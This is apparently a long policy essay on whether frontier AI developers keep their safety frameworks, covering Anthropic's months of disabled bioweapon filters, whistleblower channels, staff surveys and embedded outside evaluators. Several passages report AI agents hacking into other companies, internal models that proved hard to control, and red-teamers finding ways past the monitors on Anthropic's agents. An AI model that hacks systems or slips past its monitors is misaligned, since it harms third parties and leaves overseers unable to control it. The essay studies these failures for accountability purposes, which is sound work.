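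Some critics thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin argued that a model already in use inside OpenAI appeared to meet the definition of "Critical", and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI says its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached only "High". One successful break-in is weaker evidence than the range of tests OpenAI later ran on Astra. But OpenAI acted in August because it "cannot rule out" critical abilities, and it is hard to see how it could have ruled them out in July for a model that had just attacked another company.

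The slowdown was real but limited. Astra came out 27 days after the first announcement, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would otherwise have come out. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI stressed that this was not a pause on research or customer products. But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as reporting "great cost and delays to frontier research".

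Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that OpenAI asked California that month to require monitoring during development, a year after lobbying against SB 53. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, pointed out that such a rule would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI, though Kimura thought it might still be necessary. A commercial motive could explain why OpenAI wants other developers to be required to monitor, but not why OpenAI took on monitoring itself before any law required it.

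The Astra case counts against the first prediction. OpenAI had never specified how strong its safeguards for a "Critical" model must be, so it could have declared the existing ones sufficient and continued. Instead, it stopped some of its most valuable work. Repeated cases like this would seriously weaken the prediction, but so far there has been only one, and it came a few weeks after an incident that had made inaction very hard to defend.

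### Why did Anthropic hold back its Mythos models?

Anthropic had restricted a model for similar reasons four months earlier, in April 2026. It judged Claude Mythos Preview, which is exceptionally good at finding security flaws, too dangerous to release to the public. According to a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then to about 40 more organisations. The aim of this programme, Project Glasswing, was defensive.

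According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June, and a week later launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra cybersecurity and biological safeguards, for broader use. The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this kind. Anthropic says that three days after the launch the US government ordered it to suspend foreign access to both models, so some of the limits from then on were not Anthropic's choice.

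Neither of Anthropic's frameworks seems to have required the wait. By April the Responsible Scaling Policy no longer covered cyberattacks, and according to Gallagher, the legal framework attached no binding safeguards to its tiers. Anthropic does promise in the scaling policy to maintain the biological safeguards on Fable 5.

Anthropic deserves credit for holding back a valuable product when no rule forced it to. A company may also limit a launch for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, but Anthropic went to the trouble of organising a programme to help defenders first. But if Anthropic makes its most important safety decisions outside its framework, readers of the framework learn little about what the company will do next time.

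Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, similarly expects developers in general to change a threshold or get round it if a model technically crosses it in a way that looks harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects them to treat it as though it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far seem good. But he would prefer both companies to honour a threshold even when they think the result is wrong, because rules agreed in advance are meant to bind people who later find reasons to ignore them.

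Developers may withhold a model for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. It described the model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and said it had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may think the model is too dangerous, or that it may be too specialised for customers to want.

Unauthorized users also got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview. According to the blog post, members of a group on the chat service Discord got in by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address. Anthropic's leaders had decided carefully who should have the model, but a routine permissions failure undermined that decision.

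### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's second Risk Report of 2026, published on 14 August, revealed a much larger failure of this kind. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters did not work at all on one large body of traffic from May 2025 to April 2026.

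The traffic came from people hired by outside vendors to talk to Anthropic's models and judge the answers. Anthropic uses this work to improve the models. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a setting that turned the filters off. Anthropic meant it only for internal use, presumably so that employees could test what a model knows about dangerous biology without a filter blocking the answers. But the setting also applied to the platforms that the contractors used, which gave 50,000 people outside the company unfiltered access.

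Anthropic had left the vetting of these contractors to the vendors, and it later found that many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less capable attackers it plans for. It acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of them. Each part of the arrangement might have looked reasonable to the people responsible for it. The safety team had built filters, the exemption was for insiders, and the vendors were checking the contractors. But nobody seems to have been responsible for asking whether the exemption reached people whom Anthropic had not checked.

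Nobody noticed because the same setting also turned off the logging. Normally, when the filters flag a suspicious exchange, reviewers receive a record of it. With logging off, an employee who looked for warnings from the contractors' traffic would have found none and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. The directors of the Pike River mine were similarly reassured by a lack of bad news.

Safety engineers try to prevent a single fault from disabling both a safeguard and the alarm that would show it was missing. At Texas City, the level gauge and the backup alarm at least had to fail separately. Anthropic could have found its fault with a simple routine test, like a refinery's tests of its relief valves. It could have sent a harmless message, designed to trigger the filter, through every route people use to reach its models, and checked that the filter blocked it.

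Anthropic discovered the gap only in April 2026, as *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026) also reports. Because it had no logs, it had to go back to the raw transcripts. It used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the transcripts flagged as high-risk | Number |
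|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same systems | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts to test the models' safeguards | 378 |
| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

These numbers are fairly reassuring. Nearly all of the worrying conversations came from people whose job was to have them, and 62 is tiny beside 133 million exchanges. But a model did the sorting, and it may have missed requests whose purpose was not obvious. The result is also better evidence about the contractors than about the safeguards, because if few of them wanted to build a weapon, the review would have found little however badly Anthropic had managed their access.

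The episode complicates one of the better arguments for frameworks, which is that Anthropic built these filters to meet its ASL-3 standard. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied that standard, so the filters were off for tens of thousands of people from the start. In February 2026, while the filters were still off for the contractors, Anthropic published a Risk Report that included details of its monitoring and other safeguards.

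The third of the six predictions, that safeguards will lapse in routine work that nobody checks, fits these cases best. The contractors' traffic was that kind of work, as were the training and test runs that OpenAI had not monitored. Mowshowitz lists further admissions in the August Risk Report, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted. These cases are suggestive, but there is no comparison of internal work with public products. Confirming the prediction would require testing a random sample of safeguards from each and finding that the internal ones failed more often.

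### What does disclosure prove?

Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, although it makes the company's record look very bad. A company with a paper system would seldom do that, because its managers want the records to look good. At the Australian mines, the safest sites reported the most near misses. By the same logic, a Risk Report that lists many embarrassing faults is a better sign than one that lists none.

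Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but came round to this view. He concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new information that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but would not have expected the company to admit all of them. He adds that this depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, which no reader of the document can check.

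An admission is stronger evidence of candour if outsiders would not have found out anyway. Anthropic's account of the filters seems to have been news to everyone. OpenAI's admission that its monitoring had been incomplete is weaker evidence, because the attorneys general had quoted press reports of disconnected monitors two weeks earlier.

A developer can also publish a fault without drawing attention to it. Anthropic found the gap in April and disclosed it in August, in a 186-page report. Most of the press coverage led with another part of the report, where the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review that Anthropic could have vetoed, covered only that part. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to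 request a review of the whole report but had not used it.

The main weakness of disclosure as evidence is that a company can disclose only what it has found. The filters were missing for eleven months, which gives a rough idea of how good Anthropic was at finding this sort of fault. If its ordinary checks had a 50% chance of revealing the fault each month, the chance of it going unnoticed for that long would be 0.5¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000. With a 20% chance each month, it would still be only about 9% (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09). The checks therefore probably had less than a 20% chance each month of revealing the fault, or did not cover the contractors' platforms at all.

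A company with checks that weak is likely to have other faults that it does not know about and so cannot report, however honest its managers are. Anthropic's candour is a good reason to believe what it says about the gaps it has found, but a much weaker reason to believe that few remain. The February Risk Report, written in the ninth or tenth month of the gap, shows how unreliable a developer's sincere description of its safeguards can be when nobody has tested them.

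## Do employees trust the frameworks and report problems?

A developer can learn about faults that its checks have missed if an employee notices and reports them. At the Australian mines, workers who distrusted their managers often kept quiet. It is hard to tell whether AI developers have the same problem, because nearly all the evidence comes from resignations, open letters, press interviews and company statements. People who resign over safety or talk to journalists may not be typical of their colleagues, and company spokespeople are not. The Baker Panel had much better evidence about BP's refineries, where 72% of the workforce answered its questions.

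### What surveys have asked

In a survey by Movchan Agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them, and 40% feared losing equity, the shares that staff usually earn over several years.

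These figures may overstate the problem. The 82% includes anyone who kept quiet about even one concern, whether it was an exaggerated sales claim or a dangerous test result, and even if they reported all their others. The "AI workers" surveyed also may not work at the few companies that have frameworks. The survey suggests that money and reputation keep people quiet, but it doesn't show how often anyone at a frontier developer conceals a serious risk.

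AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI whistleblowers, has designed a survey that is closer to what is needed. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI can take it, and the questions cover what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer. AIWI asks about trivial details that only an insider would know, to keep out impostors.

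AIWI plans to publish a report but says it will not compare or rank the companies. That may encourage people to answer, but the Baker Panel's survey was useful largely because it showed how much worse Toledo and Texas City were than Cherry Point. An average across six developers could hide a serious problem at one of them.

### From gag clauses to open letters

In May 2024 several people who worked on safety left OpenAI, among them its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control more powerful future AI. Reporters then learned that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose their equity. OpenAI said it would not take anyone's equity for refusing.

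The following month, several current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the letter as background to its advice on whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes their complaint that OpenAI was putting profits and growth first. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic had also put concealed gag clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after the criticism of OpenAI. The post cites former employees, but a hostile critic wrote it.

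By 2026 staff were criticising company decisions much more openly. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

A larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its July incident, in which AI agents hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The breach rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models. A day later it had more than 1,200. They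 wanted the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise Anthropic's value, but it also suggests that colleagues with the same doubts might stay until their equity vests.

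The most serious account, published on 24 November, is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some staff also feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

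OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and a source familiar with a debate might not be an employee. The account is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weak evidence of how many people share them.

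### Fear of the technology and distrust of managers

The findings from the mines concern distrust of managers, which kept miners from reporting problems. Fear of a model should affect reporting differently, because a researcher can fear a model and still trust the people in charge of it. Such a researcher has good reason to report problems quickly.

| Evidence | Fear of the technology | Distrust of managers |
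|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Yes | Yes, over profits and gag clauses |
| Letter on military use, 2026 | Mainly about how customers use AI | Some doubt that employers would resist pressure |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | Little sign of it |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Yes | Not the main complaint |
| Mills's sources, November 2026 | Yes, said to be widespread | Yes, among some staff |

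Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", so the letter can hardly be a vote of no confidence in management. OpenAI also responded warmly, saying it hoped to contribute to government-led work on ways to slow development, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Staff may also trust their managers but doubt the framework. If nobody knows how to control a model, even the most conscientious company can follow its framework exactly and still be in danger. Much of what Mills's sources describe is this kind of failure.

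But fear can turn into distrust. If researchers tell their leaders that a model is out of control and the company changes nothing, some will conclude that nobody is listening. The complaint that executives are out of touch suggests this has begun. At the best mines, managers kept people's trust even when they turned down a request, as long as they explained why.

### Where can staff take a concern?

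Anthropic has a channel specifically for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how the channel worked when Anthropic first published its rules in December 2025. Employees could report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan at the time, or to the company's president if it concerned him. In version 2.2 of the scaling policy, Anthropic had promised a route to at least one board member for reports about the officer.

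The officer who receives these reports also helps decide whether each of Anthropic's risk assessments is adequate. An employee who thinks an assessment was careless may therefore be reporting it to someone who approved it. Anonymity protects the employee from retaliation but doesn't make the officer impartial.

In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised version with more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal route could be important because OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on what one clause meant, and an employee who is unsure what a clause means may be reluctant to accuse anyone of breaking it.

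OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025, xAI said it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees, according to *Survey Responses* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. In the institute's later questionnaire, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protected people who reported in good faith, even if they weren't certain that anyone had broken a rule. By December 2025, four of six major developers (Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI) had published no whistleblowing policy, or only fragments of one, according to AIWI.

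A private whistleblowing policy may still be good, but staff have to know it exists. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a campaigner named Koch argues that publishing a policy reminds people that they can raise a concern internally before going to a regulator or the press.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that some American whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, while others also protect people who report dangerous conditions that break no rule. This matters for AI because a model may be dangerous in a way that no legislator or framework anticipated.

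Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. At BP, reports became milder on their way to the board, so the quarterly reporting could be valuable if directors receive the original reports and not a summary.

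But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be protected, and a contractor may not be either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had called the treatment of contractors a central question for AI.

Some of the contractors who used Anthropic's models while the bioweapon filters were missing were in a position to notice that the models answered questions they should have refused. Anthropic wrote its noncompliance policy for employees and board members, and AIWI could not tell how far it covered the wider workforce. Contractors could have written to the public address that Anthropic lists for safety problems in its *Voluntary commitments*. But they may not have known that a filter should have blocked those answers, since nobody seems to have told the vendors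 that one was missing.

### Does anyone use the channels?

According to AIWI in December 2025, no major AI developer had published regular figures on how many reports it received and what it did about them. Anthropic had given some information informally for a review by METR. When Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in 2024, it presented them as findings of its own review and credited none to a staff report.

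A count of reports would help, but readers could easily misinterpret it. As with near misses at the mines, a low number can be a bad sign. A developer with no reports in a year may have had no problems, or its employees may have been afraid to report them. AIWI suggests also publishing the share of people who report anonymously, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. A rising share of signed reports, for example, would suggest growing trust. From 2027, SB 53 also requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised information each year about reports from protected employees.

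Staff have reason to be careful. AIWI cites figures from the US securities regulator, the SEC, in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, but 95% of documented retaliation was against people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have faced retaliation about six times as often as those who did not:

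(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much lower. An employer also can't retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained, so there would be a gap even at companies with well-run channels. The figures support anonymity more than they support avoiding internal channels.

Ratings of the frameworks are weak evidence of whether employees trust them and report problems. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve developers 10% or less for risk culture, which covers how a company encourages staff to take risks seriously and speak up about them. xAI scored 50% for risk culture and 75% for the speak-up part of it, although it scored only 16% overall and kept its whistleblowing policy private. A company can describe a healthy culture in a paragraph while its staff know little about the reporting channels, as happened with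 BP's refinery workers and their hotline.

AIWI found that over the past year insiders raised concerns anonymously through the press far more often than they went public under their own names. They may have given up on internal channels, or they may have tried them first and nobody acted. Either explanation would fit the fourth prediction, that staff who distrust their leaders report fewer problems inside the company, but an increase in press interest could also explain the finding. Nobody can test the prediction properly without internal reporting figures from teams that trust their leaders and teams that don't.

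### Who is the mine deputy at an AI developer?

Mine deputies had to enforce safety rules on crews of their friends, and their supervisors sometimes overruled them. Team leads who must both get a model ready for release and certify its tests may be in a similar position. This is an inference from the mines, and no one has shown it at an AI developer.

Suppose a team lead discovers two days before a launch that the team ran a biology test without some of the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities. Rerunning it would take a week. The lead's colleagues have worked on the launch for months, a senior manager has promised a date, and the framework is vague enough to allow either launching on time or delaying to rerun the test. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, although it thought there was little risk that they had seriously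 understated the model's abilities.

Money adds to the pressure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves when talking to outside reviewers, particularly if everyone gains from a release or a rise in the company's market value. A lead who delays a launch may then cost friends money, much as a deputy who stopped work could reduce the mine's output. Confidentiality agreements can also make people unsure what they may tell a reviewer. The paper recommends private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear guidance on what staff may disclose.

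AI developers can deal with this as the better mines did, by giving lower-level employees the authority to stop work and supporting them when they use it. OpenAI's rule for pausing work after an unexplained alert is promising because it makes stopping the normal response. Employees will probably learn more from how the company treats the first person who stops an expensive training run over a false alarm than from the rule itself.

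### What a useful staff survey would ask

An AI developer could use many of the statements in the Baker Panel's survey with small changes. Staff could rate how much they agree that they can challenge their manager about a model's safety without fear, that leaders care more about fixing the cause of an incident than finding someone to blame, and that safety comes second to release dates in their team. As at the refineries, staff may feel encouraged to report problems but lack confidence in how managers will respond, so the survey should ask about encouragement and response separately.

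It should also ask what people have seen and done:

- Can you explain what the framework requires in your own work?
- In the past year, did you see anything that you thought broke the framework? If so, did you report it, to whom, and what changed?
- Have you seen anyone run or write up a safety test after the company had already made the decision that depended on it?
- Has anyone overruled you, or criticised you, for stopping or delaying work over safety?
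- Would your leaders postpone a major release if the framework required it?
- Leaving aside how well your company is run, do you think anyone currently knows how to make its strongest internal model safe to release?

The last two questions would separate distrust of managers from fear of the technology. The second question would measure how many people saw a possible breach, which a count of reports cannot do. If 40 of 200 people saw one and 10 reported it, the company would know that three-quarters of those 40 had kept quiet.

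Favourable ratings need checking against what people say in private. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) compared survey ratings at a consulting firm with what the same employees told an AI interviewer about the same subjects. In 44 sessions, between 20% and 41% of employees gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantial concern, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating. They softened what they said even in these interviews. Consultants may be more guarded than AI researchers, but private interviews would show whether a developer's good scores can be trusted.

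Safety teams can be small enough for a manager to guess who gave a particular survey answer. One solution is to have people toss a coin in private before a sensitive yes-or-no question. Those who get heads say yes regardless of the truth, and the rest answer honestly. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. No single yes reveals anything for certain, but the method adds so much chance variation that it gives a reliable estimate only for a large group.

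An outside body should run the survey and include contractors. It should publish each developer's results separately, with managers' answers split from those of other staff, because the two groups' views differed sharply at Texas City. If AI developers agreed to use the same questions every year, readers could also compare companies and follow changes over time, which the Baker Panel's single survey did not allow.

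## Can law and outside examiners keep the frameworks honest?

Almost everyone who checks frontier AI developers needs the developer's permission, as would an outside body that wanted to survey its staff. How useful a check is depends largely on who chooses and pays the examiner, what the examiner can see, who can block publication, and what happens after a bad finding. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully once industrial plants stopped choosing and paying them and researchers began checking their readings.

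### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR has reviewed several sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR assessed the section on misaligned models using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

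Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret. If Anthropic had blocked an unfavorable review, outsiders might never have heard of it, so the published reviews could be the more favorable ones.

Some of METR's reviews have been critical, though. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because evidence that had emerged since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 supported the claim. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had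 changed.

A careful reader can therefore find weak reasoning in a document, but can't tell from it that a safeguard has stopped working. When Anthropic published its February report, its biology filters had been off for contractors for about nine months, and nobody could have learned that from the report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. The company can still redact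 confidential details.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic, by contrast, will pay for its evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, which is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but does not exist yet.

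The first findings from METR's closer access came on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

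The assessment is an imperfect test of the new arrangement. METR started work in August, two months before Anthropic's announcement, and did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

It did lead to an awkward finding for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

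In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. It was less sure in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but expressed more confidence than Anthropic had. The difference matters because, under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model associated with a doubling in the pace of AI progress counts as "highly capable" and brings stricter duties.

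Outsiders cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. Redaction mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

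Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and had not yet reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but an examiner who works by consent cannot reopen a closed line of inquiry and can only tell the public that it was closed.

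Evaluators with inside access have been most productive when they attacked a safeguard instead of reading about it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR says that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later found a number of vulnerabilities at OpenAI, also in three weeks. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

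These results support the fifth prediction, that reviews of documents will miss failures of practice. It is hard to see how anyone could have found the vulnerabilities by reading a framework. But an examiner with excellent access can still miss a serious fault in a system outside the exercise. While the METR employee was testing the agent monitors in March, Anthropic's biology filters were still off for tens of thousands of contractors. The exercise did not cover those filters, and Anthropic found the gap itself the following month.

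### OpenAI's narrower pilots

Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the pilots. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilots appear much more restrictive than Altman promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

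Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

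OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mills's sources, those are the models that worry employees most. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. This term is valuable if the committee reads the report, because BP's directors received only compilations, and the worst news had been removed before it reached them.

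Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, describes a larger project in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether anyone would notice them reasoning about it.

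*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps gossip out of a technical report, but it could also keep out important findings. Researchers learned from interviews that miners filled in safety cards at home, and no company would have been eager to confirm that. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

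By 4 December, Apollo had reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that the limits might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). None of the four organisations had yet published results from the pilots.

Of the other two, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment, though he welcomes the help.

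OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for a security flaw, because attackers could use the report. It makes less sense for a finding that the company broke its framework, since a month's delay would protect only the company's reputation.

### What can governments do about a broken promise?

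California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. That is about $7.7 million an hour, so the largest penalty for one violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue.

Suppose a developer of this size would lose 5% of a week's revenue, about $65 million, by delaying a model for a week to finish its tests. If it sees a one in five chance of a penalty for skipping them, the penalty would have to exceed $325 million ($65 million ÷ 0.2) for waiting to be cheaper. At $1 million per violation, a court would have to find more than 325 violations.

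Besides the risk of a fine, an investigation takes up managers' time, exposes internal emails and may frighten customers. A company that has promised investors it follows the law has even more to lose. But these consequences depend on someone bringing a case, and no penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic seems to have believed what it wrote about its safeguards in February. A court might still ask whether that description was reasonable when nobody had tested the safeguards on every route to the models.

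New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will go further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit at least means someone checks without waiting for a complaint. But auditors who only compare documents with other documents would miss the same kinds of problems at an AI developer that auditors missed at Longford.

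The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. 3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $2 billion, though the maximum fine would be lower because the law uses the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has grown quickly.

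| Check | Who chooses and pays? | What does the examiner see? | Who can block publication? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic agreed to it; METR takes no payment | The internal Risk Report alone | Anthropic, by veto or redaction | Anthropic decides |
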